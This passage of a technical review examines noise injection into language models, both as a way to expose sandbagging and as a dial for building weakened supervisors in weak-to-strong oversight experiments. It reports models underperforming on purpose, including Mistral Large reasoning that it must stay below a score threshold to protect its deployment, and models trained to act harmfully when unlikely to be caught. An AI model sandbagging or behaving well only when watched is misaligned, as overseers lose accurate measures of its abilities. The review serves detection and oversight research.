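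Tice and colleagues obtained better evidence by varying the requested score. They told Llama-3-8B to answer at most x% of AI2 questions correctly, and changed only x between prompts. For x of 70 or more, the model scored about 75%, its normal level. For every x below 70, noise raised the score by more than 10%. At x = 60, a model that followed the instruction would score around 60%. Random answers would lower that score towards 25%, so noise could raise it only if the model used knowledge it had been holding back.

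Selection could account for part of that rise. The honest φ for the same model and benchmark was only 1.03, but answers close to the boundary between compliance and normal behaviour may vary more under noise. The experiment still makes it hard to attribute the multiple-choice results entirely to guessing. Tice and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on MMLU with 100 draws at one well-chosen σ. They report that the best score kept rising with more draws, but more slowly as it approached the model's normal score, which is far above 25% for both models.

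### Problems that guessing cannot solve

GSM8K largely avoids the problem of chance because each answer is a number that the model has to work out. A scrambled model scores close to zero, so noise can raise the score only if the model still does the calculation. This makes the GSM8K results the best test of whether noise can remove underperformance and leave ability intact.

Mistral Large scored 66.6% on 30 problems with the note that penalised success, while two noised versions solved all 30. Picking the best of many noised versions is unlikely to explain the perfect scores. A model with an independent two-thirds chance on each problem would solve all 30 about five times in a million, and the chance of at least one perfect score among 500 such models is about 0.3%. If the problems varied in difficulty but the average chance stayed the same, both figures would be lower.

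The written reasoning supports the same interpretation. In one wrong answer, Mistral Large reasoned that it had to stay below the threshold to protect its deployment. It mentioned such consequences less often as the noise grew, and the two versions with perfect scores didn't mention the note at all. Removing a phrase about the monitoring of answers from the system prompt was also enough to restore full performance.

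The LessWrong post *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, when prompted to underperform on GSM8K, most often did so by skipping the working and beginning with the final answer. Across the noised models, accuracy closely tracked how often this happened. With the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped the working at any noise level.

In this case noise mostly restored a habit of writing out the steps. The model chooses between writing out the steps and guessing at the start of its answer, so changing one token can change everything after it. The earlier margin calculation can show why noise might change that choice first. Suppose that under the sandbagging prompt the token that skips the steps leads its competitor by a margin of 1, while each of the 100 critical tokens in the calculation has a margin of 4. Suppose also that the model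 gets a problem right if and only if it writes out the steps correctly.

| Noise in the margin, s | Working restored | Calculation correct | Sandbagging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 16% | 99.7% | 16% |
| 1.25 | 21% | 93% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 10% | 3% |

An honest model always writes out the steps, so its score would follow the "Calculation correct" column, staying flat and then collapsing. The sandbagging score rises and falls over the same range. Both curves come from the same network with the same noise, but they differ because the sandbagging score depends on a decision with a small margin.

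The example also helps explain why only some draws reveal the hidden ability. Weight noise causes similar errors on similar inputs, and answers to different problems begin similarly, so one draw might restore the working on almost every problem and another on almost none. If the errors were identical on every problem, 16% of draws at s = 1 would restore the working on all of them, and 58% of sets of five draws would include at least one such draw. Taking the best of several draws is a sensible way to find hidden ability, but it makes φ a poor summary of noise's usual effect.

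This calculation doesn't explain the reversals mentioned earlier, in which scaling up a harmful draw made it helpful. In the simplest version, a draw that favours skipping the working should favour it more as the noise is scaled up, so the effect of noise on the first token may be nonlinear. The LessWrong post also describes errors that don't depend on skipping the working, such as a solution that has a monster rising every year instead of every hundred years. To correct an error like that, noise would have to change how the model interprets the problem.

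Results for password-locked mathematics models are mixed. Tice and colleagues report a large φ of 5.0 for DeepSeek-Math-7B, but its standard error of 1.67 implies a standard deviation of about 3.7 between repeated tests. This model had learned to imitate a much weaker one, so its starting score was probably very low. A rise from 2% to 10% would give the same ratio as a rise from 15% to 75%.

A separate experiment added random activation vectors to a password-locked model and tested it on 32 harder mathematics problems. When the model always chose its most probable token, the noise did not improve its performance. With random sampling, even the best of 100 vectors improved it only slightly. Further training on the best attempts from noised models did not help either. Yet a vector found by optimisation raised a password-locked DeepSeek model's score from 3% to 23%, so the ability was still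 present but random noise seldom recovered it.

The difference from the LessWrong result probably arises because a model that imitates a weaker model makes worse choices throughout its solution, so no single token can restore the good version. A similar contrast appeared when a prompt told Qwen2.5-7B to answer like a toddler who can't count. Activation noise raised accuracy considerably when the model had to answer immediately, but only moderately when it could reason first. When it could reason, however, the model often ignored the instruction and reasoned properly even without noise, which left less underperformance to remove.

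The comparison between password-locked models isn't exact, because Tice and colleagues added noise to the weights throughout the model's linear layers, while the activation experiment added it to the activations of a single layer and used harder problems. Solving a harder problem may require more of the network to stay intact, so the noise may destroy that ability soon after it disrupts the imitation.

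### When an ordinary model also improves

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested noise on models designed to escape detection. A red team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tasks, and a blue team tried to identify the underperforming ones without knowing how the red team had trained them. The researchers tested noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

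Researchers applied noise to two models based on Llama-3.3-70B, code-named Cedar and Oak. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the token probabilities of a weaker model. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 (reported spread 0.116) on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 (spread 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent, and much smaller than for models prompted to sandbag, whose ratio was typically about 2.

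Noise recovered useful ability in a few cases. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. If the noise sweeps started from Cedar's usual scores of 75% and 37%, its scores rose to about 94% and 46%. With the password, Cedar scored 90% and 45%. GPQA questions have four options, so randomised answers would score about 25% and can't explain the 46%.

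Noise also improved the same models when they were given the password, often by nearly as much, which makes it harder to use for detecting sandbagging. The researchers compared each model's score with that of the original Llama before the red team's training. Noise tended to raise a model's score more the further it had fallen below the original, with a correlation of 0.74. The relationship was similar with and without the password, so they conclude that noise detects underperformance whatever the cause.

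That conclusion is plausible, but part of the correlation may come from how they calculated it. A low score makes the drop from the original look larger and also reduces the denominator of the improvement ratio. A chance gain of five percentage points gives a ratio of 1.06 for a model at 90% and 1.14 for one at 37%. Comparing gains in percentage points on new questions would remove much of this effect.

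Even an unmodified model may not show its full ability on a standard test. In the same study, training Llama-3.1-8B, the honest reference model, on a single correct demonstration from BIG-Bench Hard raised its score from 61% to 71%. "Honest" therefore means that a model isn't hiding ability on purpose, but it may still have room to improve because the prompt or answer format doesn't suit it.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, offer a more direct challenge to the premise that noise almost never substantially improves an honest model. (This is a different Gan from the one behind the answer-key formula.) They measured how often random weight noise improves a model's score s by at least a margin m:

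δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ stands for the original weights and ε for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005, the middle of the range that Tice and colleagues used. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The proportion of draws that improved reasoning scores increased steadily with model size, including for gains of 5%. If the trend continues in larger models, a rise in score under noise will become weaker evidence of sandbagging.

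These results are hard to reconcile with the response curves Chen and colleagues measured. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B lost about half its coding score at the same σ of 0.005, and results varied little between noise draws. Different tasks and scoring methods may explain some of the disagreement. Gan and Isola acknowledge that benchmark scores can be sensitive to small changes in style and format, and that part of the improvement comes from better formatting. A model that often loses points for formatting could score higher with noise even if its reasoning got slightly worse.

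They also used the effect to build a method called RandOpt, which generates many noised models, selects the ones that score best on a small set of examples, and takes a majority vote of their answers. With 50 selected models, it mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training. In the most extreme case, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

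Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without adding noise to the weights. Instead, they added a random value to each token's logit, keeping the same values for every step and every question. This makes each version of the model slightly more likely to use some words and less likely to use others. They then selected and combined the versions as before.

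On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this method raised OLMo-3-7B's score from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight noise with the same number of draws and voters reached 74.7%. Ordinary random sampling from the original model, with 50 votes and no selection, reached 77.7%. A single model made by averaging the weights of several noised versions scored 62.0%, slightly below the original.

Most of the benefit on this test therefore comes from voting, and the scores don't show that any one noised model is much better than the original. This limits the challenge to Tice and colleagues, whose φ applies to individual models and stayed at or below 1.14 in their honest results. Some individual noised models do improve, and evolution strategies rely on these improvements, though each may be tiny.

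The result of Dufour and colleagues also suggests that noise may sometimes reverse sandbagging without disabling any elaborate mechanism for hiding ability. A random change in word preferences can make a model less likely to open with a bare answer, and on GSM8K that alone may be enough to bring back its reasoning.

### Uneven damage

Clymer and colleagues studied how noise changes a model's choices rather than its score. They trained 18 versions of LLaMA-13B to choose the harmless of two actions in every scenario, and another 18 to choose the harmful one when they were unlikely to be caught. They compared each well-behaved model with each deceptive one, 324 pairs in all, using only prompts on which both had chosen the same action. As activation noise grew, the deceptive models shifted towards harmful choices, while the others changed relatively little. Picking the model with the larger shift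 identified the deceptive one in 98% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

With only two actions to choose from, a model answering at random would also choose harmful actions more often. But the well-behaved models stayed stable under the same noise, so general confusion probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The noise vector didn't need any particular meaning to work. Clymer and colleagues also built a vector intended to make a model act as if it were safe to misbehave, and subtracting it worked as well as adding it. Good behaviour seems to have been less stable when it depended on the risk of being caught than when it applied everywhere.

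In a preliminary test, the models' output gradually became less sensible as the activation noise increased. A harmful choice can thus appear while a model's writing is still coherent, just as Mistral Large stopped referring to the developer's note while it could still solve the problems. Random activation noise also made Qwen2.5-7B's explanations more likely to mention that it had picked an answer because of a mark printed beside it, which they normally omitted. Noise can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse some requests.

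Abilities can separate from one another in the same way. Gan and Isola tested 500 noise draws on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story completion and chemistry, and ranked the draws on each task. They measured disagreement between the rankings as

D = 1 − average correlation between tasks.

A D value near 0 means the same draws do well on every task, and a value near 1 means a draw's success on one task barely predicts its success on another. D rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. The draws that most improved one task tended to lower scores on others, so a noised model with an unchanged mathematics score may have lost ability in chemistry.

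Noise therefore doesn't degrade all of a model's behaviours at the same time. A behaviour with a small margin can fail while one with a larger margin survives. In a sandbagging test, it helps if the model stops following the instruction to answer badly before it loses the ability to answer well. But a weakened supervisor might stop following an instruction to check every step of an argument, or to judge only from the evidence provided. It could then give poor judgments while its score on a knowledge test stayed on the plateau.

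Noise can improve a supervisor's performance if its original prompt kept it from using its full ability. Before adding noise, an experimenter can reduce this risk by finding a prompt and format that work well. Testing the noised model on the supervision task, with the instructions it will receive in the experiment, would show whether noise has made it worse at following instructions, which a general benchmark would miss.

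## Whether the noise level can be used to set a chosen level of ability

To get a model that scores 50% on a test, an experimenter could look for the σ that lowers a stronger model's score to 50%. No published study appears to have done this with random noise in a language model and then checked whether the setting held for new questions, new noise draws or other tasks. The evidence comes from response curves that researchers measured for other reasons, and from a few studies that chose a noise level by its effect on accuracy.

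### What a usable dial needs

For the noise level σ to set a chosen level of ability, the score should fall steadily as σ rises, so that each target score corresponds to one value of σ. The score should also fall gradually enough that small errors in σ have small effects. Different random draws of noise at the same σ should give similar scores, and a σ that weakens the model by the right amount on one task should weaken it by roughly the same amount on others.

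The decline is fairly steady once the noise is strong enough to end the plateau. In Chen and colleagues' coding sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, the score never rose as σ increased from 0.001 to 0.006, although it stayed at 74% from 0.0035 to 0.004. The effect of weaker noise is less predictable. Gan and Isola found some tasks on which most random draws of noise raised accuracy, so an experimenter trying to weaken a model slightly could end up improving it slightly.

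The range of useful settings is narrow. In the coding sweep, 10% of the fall in score is complete at a σ of about 0.0031 and 90% at about 0.0056, a ratio of 1.8. A coding score of 30% lies on the steepest part of the curve, and staying within 5 points of it would require σ to be accurate to within about 1.4%.

The evidence is mixed on whether the same noise level reliably produces the same level of ability. Chen and colleagues report that different random draws of noise gave nearly identical curves, and that subtracting a draw from the weights had almost the same effect as adding it. But on the steepest part of the coding curve, even a slight difference in strength between draws would matter. Gan and Isola found that draws at σ = 0.005 varied enough that selecting the best ones was worthwhile.

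Noise settings transfer poorly between tasks and models. Plateaus differ in width between tasks, so a σ partway down the coding curve can leave general knowledge almost untouched. Even within one model family, Fornasiere and colleagues found that the largest usable activation noise was 0.10 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for Qwen3-32B. When Tice and colleagues looked for hidden ability on MMLU, the most effective weight noise was 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B and 0.0004 for Mistral-7B. The best σ for exposing ability may not be the best for reducing it, but a threefold difference in σ is far too large when the aim is to set a chosen level of ability.

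### Studies that chose noise by its effect on accuracy

In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) wanted several noisy versions of a model's reasoning, so that agreement between them would show when an answer was reliable. For part of its reasoning, up to eight steps, the model fed its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing a token. Jerge and Evans added noise to these vectors, measured the noise relative to each vector's length, and plotted accuracy for five models.

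An S-shaped curve fitted to each model's results accounted for at least 94% of the variation in scores (R² ≥ 0.94). Jerge and Evans then chose a relative noise of 0.2, at which accuracy stayed within 2 to 5% of its original level.

The regular shape is encouraging, but a high R² doesn't guarantee that a chosen noise level will produce a score close to the target. If the scores in a sweep have a standard deviation of 25 points, an R² of 0.94 leaves errors of about 6 points around the fitted curve. The flat stretches at either end are easy to fit, so the errors could be larger in the middle, where most target scores would lie. Jerge and Evans also needed only a setting near the plateau, where a small error in σ has little effect on the score.

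In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), researchers fixed a rule for choosing σ in advance. They wanted noise that made a model succeed on some of its repeated attempts and fail on others. Among the settings that lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points and gave such mixed results at least 30% of the time, they would choose the one that gave them most often. If no setting met both conditions, they would apply only the accuracy limit. The table shows some of the accuracies they measured, in percent.

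| σ | GPT-2, noise from step 0 | GPT-2, noise from step 3 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 54.3 |
| 1 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 53.6 |
| 1.5 | 30.0 | 37.4 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 32.1 | 52.3 |
| 3 | not listed | not listed | 49.0 |
| 4 | not listed | not listed | 43.8 |

Applied to these results, the rule selects σ = 1.5 from step 3 for GPT-2, with a loss of 4.9 points, and σ = 2 for LLaMA, with a loss of 2.0 points. The rule could not get closer to its limit for LLaMA because the next setting tested, σ = 3, lowers performance by 5.3 points.

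These declines are more gradual than the coding collapse, especially for LLaMA, which lost only about 10 points as σ rose from 0.5 to 4. However, the GPT-2 figures are averaged over 16 attempts per problem and three random seeds, and such averaging can make a steep fall look gradual.

*Exploring Sampling Techniques for Generating Melodies with a Transformer Language Model* (2023) comes closer to what an oversight experiment would need. The researchers deliberately degraded a 21-layer music model by adding Gaussian noise to every weight matrix. They drew the noise once, so every comparison used the same degraded model. The noise raised the model's loss on test melodies from 0.30 to 0.36. That increase measures the damage, but loss alone doesn't show how well the model performs a task.

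### Calibrating the noise

Because settings carry over so poorly, an experimenter has to calibrate σ separately for each model and task. The prompt, token limit and number of attempts should match those in the experiment itself. The number of attempts matters because voting across them can hide the damage. In Jerge and Evans's tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.8% on grade-school mathematics with a relative noise of 0.5 and a majority vote over five attempts, compared with 71.0% for a single attempt without noise.

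The following procedure combines published methods for finding a usable range with the checks that a target score requires.

1. Test one draw at several orders of magnitude, then narrow the range to settings that change the score but leave the output readable, as Shahani and Scheutz did. Tice and colleagues used the same upper limit.

2. Sweep the range where the score falls, increasing σ by a constant percentage. With equal steps of 0.0001, as Tice and colleagues used, one step changes the noise by 2% near σ = 0.005 but by 25% near 0.0004. Steps of 5% cover a doubling of σ in about 15 levels. If the score drops sharply between two levels, test more levels between them, as Fornasiere and colleagues did for some of their models.

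3. Repeat the sweep with at least five draws, rescaling each one and keeping its curve separate. Testing each draw both added and subtracted gives two damaged models, and averaging their scores cancels any effect that simply reverses with the sign of the noise.

4. Fit a curve to the scores. A common choice is

 S(σ) = c + (S₀ − c) ÷ (1 + (σ/σ₅₀)ᵏ),

 where S₀ is the score without noise, c is the score after the collapse, σ₅₀ is the noise scale halfway down, and k sets the steepness. The estimated setting for a target score T is then

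 σ = σ₅₀ × ((S₀ − T) ÷ (T − c))^(1/k).

 The size of the errors near T matters more than the fit over the whole sweep.

5. Test the exact model that the experiment will use, with its own noise draw, on questions that played no part in choosing σ.

6. Read a sample of the output and count answers that are empty, unfinished or in an unusable format. If these account for most of the fall, the noise has mainly stopped the model from giving answers, and the score says little about how good its answers are.

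The main sweep requires 30,000 answers for each task: 400 questions for each of five noise draws at 15 noise levels. Subtracting each draw as well as adding it doubles that number.

The final check may show that noise isn't usable for a particular model. Shahani and Scheutz's activation noise, for example, took Qwen2.5-7B straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output, although a finer search might have found a narrow usable range between the two. Weight noise may work better for this model, since it lowered the model's coding score through several intermediate values, and a program has to be coherent to pass its tests.

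However, readable text is not enough to pass the check. Shahani and Scheutz found polished answers with hidden arithmetic errors, and messier ones that reached the correct result after the model corrected itself. Jerge and Evans found that at some noise levels their models switched between English and Chinese when answering English questions. In one example, the mixed-language answer was correct and the English one was wrong. An automatic scorer would accept such a mixed-language answer, but a person or another model relying on it as a supervisor's judgment might not understand it.

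### How precise the setting must be

An example shows how much precision a steep curve requires. Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 20% along the curve in step 4, and the middle 80% of the fall, from 74% to 26%, happens as σ increases by a factor of 1.5. The steepness k is then ln 81 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 10.8. The experimenter wants a score of 50%, which is halfway down the curve.

| Error in σ | Resulting score |
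|---|---|
| 10% too low | 66% |
| 5% too low | 58% |
| 3% too low | 55% |
| None | 50% |
| 3% too high | 45% |
| 5% too high | 42% |
| 10% too high | 36% |

Keeping the score within 5 points of the target requires setting σ to within about 3% of the correct value. Most of the sweeps described so far used steps wider than that over at least part of their range.

The experimenter also has to measure the score accurately enough to know whether σ is right. If the model answers 50 of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard error is 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. On this curve, σ could then be anywhere from about 6% too low to 6% too high.

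A 100-question test therefore can't confirm that the setting is within the 3% tolerance. The standard error falls to 2.5 points with 400 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. At 400 questions, the 95% interval roughly matches the 5-point target. These errors include only the variation from the choice of questions. If the experimenter calibrates with one noise draw and runs the experiment with another, a 5% difference in the strength of the draws moves the score by another 8 points.

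### Why an average over draws can mislead

An average response curve can be much smoother than the curves of the individual draws. Suppose that every noised model scores 80% up to a threshold and 20% beyond it, with nothing in between, and that each draw has a different threshold. The average score at a given σ is

20% + 60% × the share of draws that have not yet reached their threshold.

If the thresholds are spread in the right way, this average follows the same curve as the worked example. At the midpoint it is 50%, but half of the draws score 80% and the other half 20%. An experimenter who chooses σ from the average curve and makes one noised model will get either a nearly undamaged model or a useless one.

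The problem shows up in the spread of scores between draws. In this extreme case, scores at the midpoint have a standard deviation of 30 points. If all draws followed the same gradual curve, testing each on a fresh set of 100 questions would give a standard deviation of only about 5 points.

Real models probably lie between these extremes. The single draw behind the coding curve passed through several intermediate scores, so an abrupt drop from full ability to none is not inevitable. But if individual curves were even moderately steeper than the average, σ would have to be set more precisely. For example, if σ had to rise by a factor of 1.2 to cover the middle 80% of each draw's fall, but by 1.5 for the average, holding one model within 5 points of the midpoint would require σ to be right within about 1.4% instead of 3%.

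Someone who needs one fixed weak model should therefore calibrate σ for the specific draw they intend to use. They can keep the draw's random values fixed, test a σ halfway between one that leaves the model's score too high and one that makes it too low, and repeat until the score is close enough. If a tiny change in σ makes the score jump past the target, trying another draw is probably easier. They should save the weights of the version they choose.

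An experiment that doesn't need a fixed model can draw new noise for each question, and low-rank adapters make these repeated draws practical. The expected score then follows the curve of average score against noise level. But if the score under each individual draw drops abruptly as noise increases, this amounts to sending some questions to a capable model and the rest to a badly degraded one.

It might also be possible to train one fixed model on the answers of many noised ones. Gan and Isola did this with the 50 best-scoring noised versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The resulting model scored 74.9% on GSM8K, close to the 76.4% the 50 versions achieved by voting. They aimed to improve the model, but the same method might reproduce an intermediate level of weakness. However, it needs a training run, and avoiding one was among the main attractions of noise.

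### Ways to make the dial easier to set

Adding noise to only some layers may shift the fall in ability to a higher σ without making it more gradual. If the errors from m layers are independent and similar in size, the total noise is proportional to σ√m. Reducing the number of noised layers from 32 to 8 therefore halves the total, and doing the same damage requires doubling σ. The fall then begins and ends at twice the original σ, so the ratio between those two values is unchanged.

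The GPT-2 results in *Calibrated Reading* fit this pattern, although the noise was limited to some reasoning steps instead of some layers. Noise that began at step 3 had to be roughly 1.4 times as strong as noise from step 0 to cause the same loss of accuracy. If starting at step 3 halves the number of noised steps and errors are independent, the expected factor is √2, or about 1.41. The comparison uses only a few points, but it suggests that the curve shifted without becoming much wider.

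Choosing which layers to noise may still help if it limits the total damage, as adding noise to only a few experts in a mixture-of-experts model would. The choice of layers can also affect the result. Fornasiere and colleagues found that models located a noised sentence slightly better when the noise affected only the first third of the layers than when it affected all of them. That test measured detection rather than lost ability, so it doesn't show which layers would give the most gradual decline.

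Scaling the noise to each layer's weights mainly makes settings easier to compare. Jerge and Evans could use one relative noise level for all five of their models, although one model worked only after they changed which layer supplied the vector. But rescaling multiplies σ by a constant in each layer, so it doesn't generally make the fall in ability more gradual. The experimenter still needs to calibrate each model, because even a 10% difference in sensitivity would move the score in the worked example by about 15 points.

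For someone who needs a fixed model, it is more promising to choose among several noise draws by their measured scores. In the worked example, if the standard deviation of the draws' strength is 5%, the standard deviation of their true scores at the midpoint is about 8 points. About 46% of draws would then score within 5 points of the target, and a set of five would include at least one of these about 95% of the time.

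Testing this many draws takes little compute. Gan and Isola tested 2,000 noised versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and combined the best 50 in 3.2 minutes on 200 GH200 processors. That is about 20 seconds of processor time per version, though longer tests would take more.

Selection does introduce a bias. Suppose the draws have an average true score of 60% with the same 8-point spread, and the experimenter keeps one that scores 50% on a 100-question test. Part of its low score is probably bad luck, so its true score is more likely to be about 53%. This bias largely disappears if the experimenter first adjusts σ so that the average draw scores near the target. The experimenter can then confirm the choice with new questions.

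Noised models tend to be specialists, so a draw selected on one task may still have the wrong level of ability on another. An experimenter could select draws on several tasks, but each added task would rule out more draws.

A simpler option avoids the steep part of the curve altogether. The experimenter keeps both the original model and a heavily noised version, and sends a random share q of the questions to the noised one. The expected score is

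(1 − q) × original score + q × noised score.

With scores of 80% and 20%, the resulting score is 80 − 60q. Setting q to 0.25 gives 65%, and 0.5 gives 50%. An error of 0.08 in q changes the score by about 5 percentage points. The value of σ hardly matters as long as the noised model is well past its collapse but still gives answers in a usable form.

If each attempt at a question is randomly assigned to the original or the noised model with q = 0.5, someone who asks the same question five times has a 97% chance of reaching the original at least once. Assigning each question permanently to one model prevents this, although reworded versions of the question might need the same assignment. A long conversation should also stay with one model, because the original could otherwise correct the noised model's earlier mistakes.

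Mixing answers from the original model and a noised one gives precise control of the average score, but it doesn't produce a uniformly weaker model. The mixture answers some questions with full ability and others with almost none. On a multiple-choice test, if the noised model's answers are no better than chance, the experimenter could replace them with randomly chosen options and get the same expected score without adding noise.

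## Whether a noised model behaves like a genuinely weaker one

Two supervisors that each label 70% of examples correctly can teach very different things to a student, the stronger model trained on their labels. If a supervisor's mistakes are random, most examples of each kind still have the right label, and a student with enough data can learn the right rule. But a student may learn the mistake if its supervisor gets every question of a certain kind wrong, because those labels form a consistent pattern. A noised model could therefore match a smaller model's score and still be a poor substitute for it in an oversight experiment.

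### Which mistakes a student learns

Burns and colleagues measured how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which could happen only if the student copied some of the supervisor's errors. On language tasks, students recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap when training stopped at their peak true test score than when it ran to the end. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

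To find out which errors students copy, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. They used a set of science questions and compared three kinds of faulty labels.

- In the first test, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisor.
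- In the second, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as accurate as those of the weak classifiers. The student scored substantially higher than the labels it had learned from.
- In the third, they took the labels of a classifier with 300 features and added random flips. The student ended up close to the score of that classifier. It had averaged out the flips and kept the classifier's own errors.

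The third test may be the best guide to how a noised model would behave. If noise adds random errors to a capable model's own errors, a student trained on its labels could learn to ignore the random ones and end up about as good as the model was before the noise. The experiment would then seem to show excellent weak-to-strong generalization, even though the noised model's labels still contained most of its original knowledge.

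Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on several sets of labels, each with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. They flipped labels at random in one set, and in others flipped those of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the examples on which a strong model was least confident or most confidently correct. The share of the gap that students recovered varied greatly between these sets. Students quickly learned the errors tied to prompt length, but often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random. Burns and colleagues warn that random noise is "very disanalogous" to the human errors this research is meant to represent.

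Adding the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt made imitation as easy as possible. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, even though the supervisor was as accurate as before.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of the same effect. For the simplest kind of linear student, trained with unlimited data on one supervisor's labels,

student's squared error = A + ‖Pe‖².

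Here e is the supervisor's error, P keeps only the part of that error that the student can represent, and A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out any supervisor error it cannot represent and inherits the rest in full. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the largest component of the supervisors' error and 6 when it can.

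Fine-tuning a language model isn't linear, so the formula applies to it only loosely, but a further result is still a useful warning. Li and Cai construct two sets of correct answers that are both compatible with the same supervisor labels. The student does worse than its supervisor under one set and better under the other. An experimenter can't tell which set applies from unlabelled data, however much there is, and so needs some correct labels to find out how harmful a supervisor's errors are.

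Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify some faults in a teacher that a student can correct. In a simple regression model, a student can compensate for a teacher that has too little regularization and so has fitted accidental details of its training data. In another model, the student learns easy features of the task from the teacher and uses its own broader pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture. A small teacher may lack these hard features altogether, whereas a noised one probably has them in a damaged form.

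### Between random and systematic

A noised model's errors are partly random and partly systematic, and the balance depends on how the experimenter draws the noise. A student model can in principle learn the errors caused by fixed weight noise because they are consistent, but it can't learn those caused by fresh noise, which keep changing.

Suppose a dataset consists of many groups of nearly identical yes-or-no questions, and two noised supervisors each answer 70% correctly. The first has fixed noise, so it gives the same answer to every question in a group and gets 30% of the groups entirely wrong. A student that learns the most common label in each group will also score 70%. The second supervisor has fresh noise for every question, so about 30% of the labels in each group are wrong. The most common label is still correct in nearly every group, and the student scores close to 100%. If the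 student would reach 100% with perfect labels, the gap recovered is 0 with the first supervisor and about 1 with the second.

Real questions are less alike than this, so the difference should be smaller, but the choice between fixed and fresh noise could still decide the outcome of a weak-to-strong experiment. This is also a reason against two of the methods suggested earlier for controlling a model's average score: drawing new noise for each question, and sending a random share of questions to a heavily noised model. Both make the errors in the labels more like random flips, which make the student's task too easy.

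### What the errors look like

Shahani and Scheutz found that on contest problems, a noised reasoning model usually keeps the plan of a solution but makes arithmetic errors. The share of its finished answers that were wrong rose from one in five without noise to three in four at σ = 0.008. People who are weak at mathematics also make arithmetic errors, but they often fail earlier by choosing the wrong method. A student that learns from the noised model's written solutions would still see mostly correct methods.

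Without noise, the model sometimes got stuck in a loop, correcting its own work until it ran out of tokens. A little noise seemed to break some of these loops, which may explain the slight early drop in unfinished answers, though the drop could also be due to chance.

The noised model also appeared to check its work more often. To test this, Shahani and Scheutz gave the model partly incorrect solutions to continue. It corrected the visible errors about 83% of the time both with no noise and with low noise. They conclude that the noised model probably wasn't better at checking but had more mistakes to notice. This is a problem for someone who wants a weak judge, because low noise might damage a model's own calculations without making it worse at finding errors in the work it is given, which is most of what a judge has to do.

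Changes in formatting can make the loss or gain of ability look larger than it is. Gan and Isola analysed an ensemble of 50 noised versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the versions selected for high scores in mathematics. Compared with the original model, the ensemble gained 12.3 percentage points by correcting wrong answers and 19.0 points by putting answers that were already right into the required format. Noise that hasn't been selected this way could presumably disrupt formatting just as easily. A smaller model with the same score as a noised one might format its answers perfectly but get more of them wrong.

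There seems to be no published measurement of how well a noised language model's confidence matches its accuracy as its ability declines. The earlier margin calculation suggests that confidence and accuracy could diverge. If the correct answer to a two-option question leads by a margin of 4, the original model's confidence is 98%. The table shows the effect of adding noise with standard deviation s to that margin.

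| Noise in the margin, s | Answers correct | Average confidence in the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 92% |
| 6 | 75% | 93% |

In the calculation, stronger noise makes the model wrong more often but also gives wrong answers large margins, so confidence hardly changes. The calculation leaves out normalisation inside the model, which could shrink the margins and reduce confidence. If noised models are overconfident, their labels could be especially harmful. *Trust Functions* (2026), which studies when a student model should rely on a weak teacher, cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when the data differ from those the teacher learned from.

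It is also unclear whether noise makes a model fail hard questions before easy ones. Chen and colleagues found wider plateaus on easier benchmarks, but that compares whole benchmarks rather than individual questions. Burns and colleagues define a question's difficulty by the smallest model in a series that answers it correctly, provided that all the larger models do too. If adding noise had the same effect as making a model smaller, a noised model would fail the questions that only large models can answer and still answer the rest.

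A simple way to test whether a noised model behaves like a genuinely weaker one is to compare their saved answers and count the questions both get right. Suppose a noised large model and a genuine small model each answer half of the questions correctly. Both will be right on about 25% of the questions if their failures are independent, and on 50% if they fail exactly the same ones. The real overlap would probably be somewhere in between, because noise is more likely to change answers the large model chose by a small margin, and many of those questions are also hard.

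### The resampling test

Drawing the noise many times and taking a vote over the resulting answers can show whether a noised model still has its original knowledge. If the vote restores the original score, the knowledge is still there, and each noised version scores low because of random interference.

Dufour and colleagues prove when such a vote succeeds. As the number of independent draws grows, the vote settles on the answer that noised models give most often. With K draws and n possible answers, the probability of this is at least

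1 − (n − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2),

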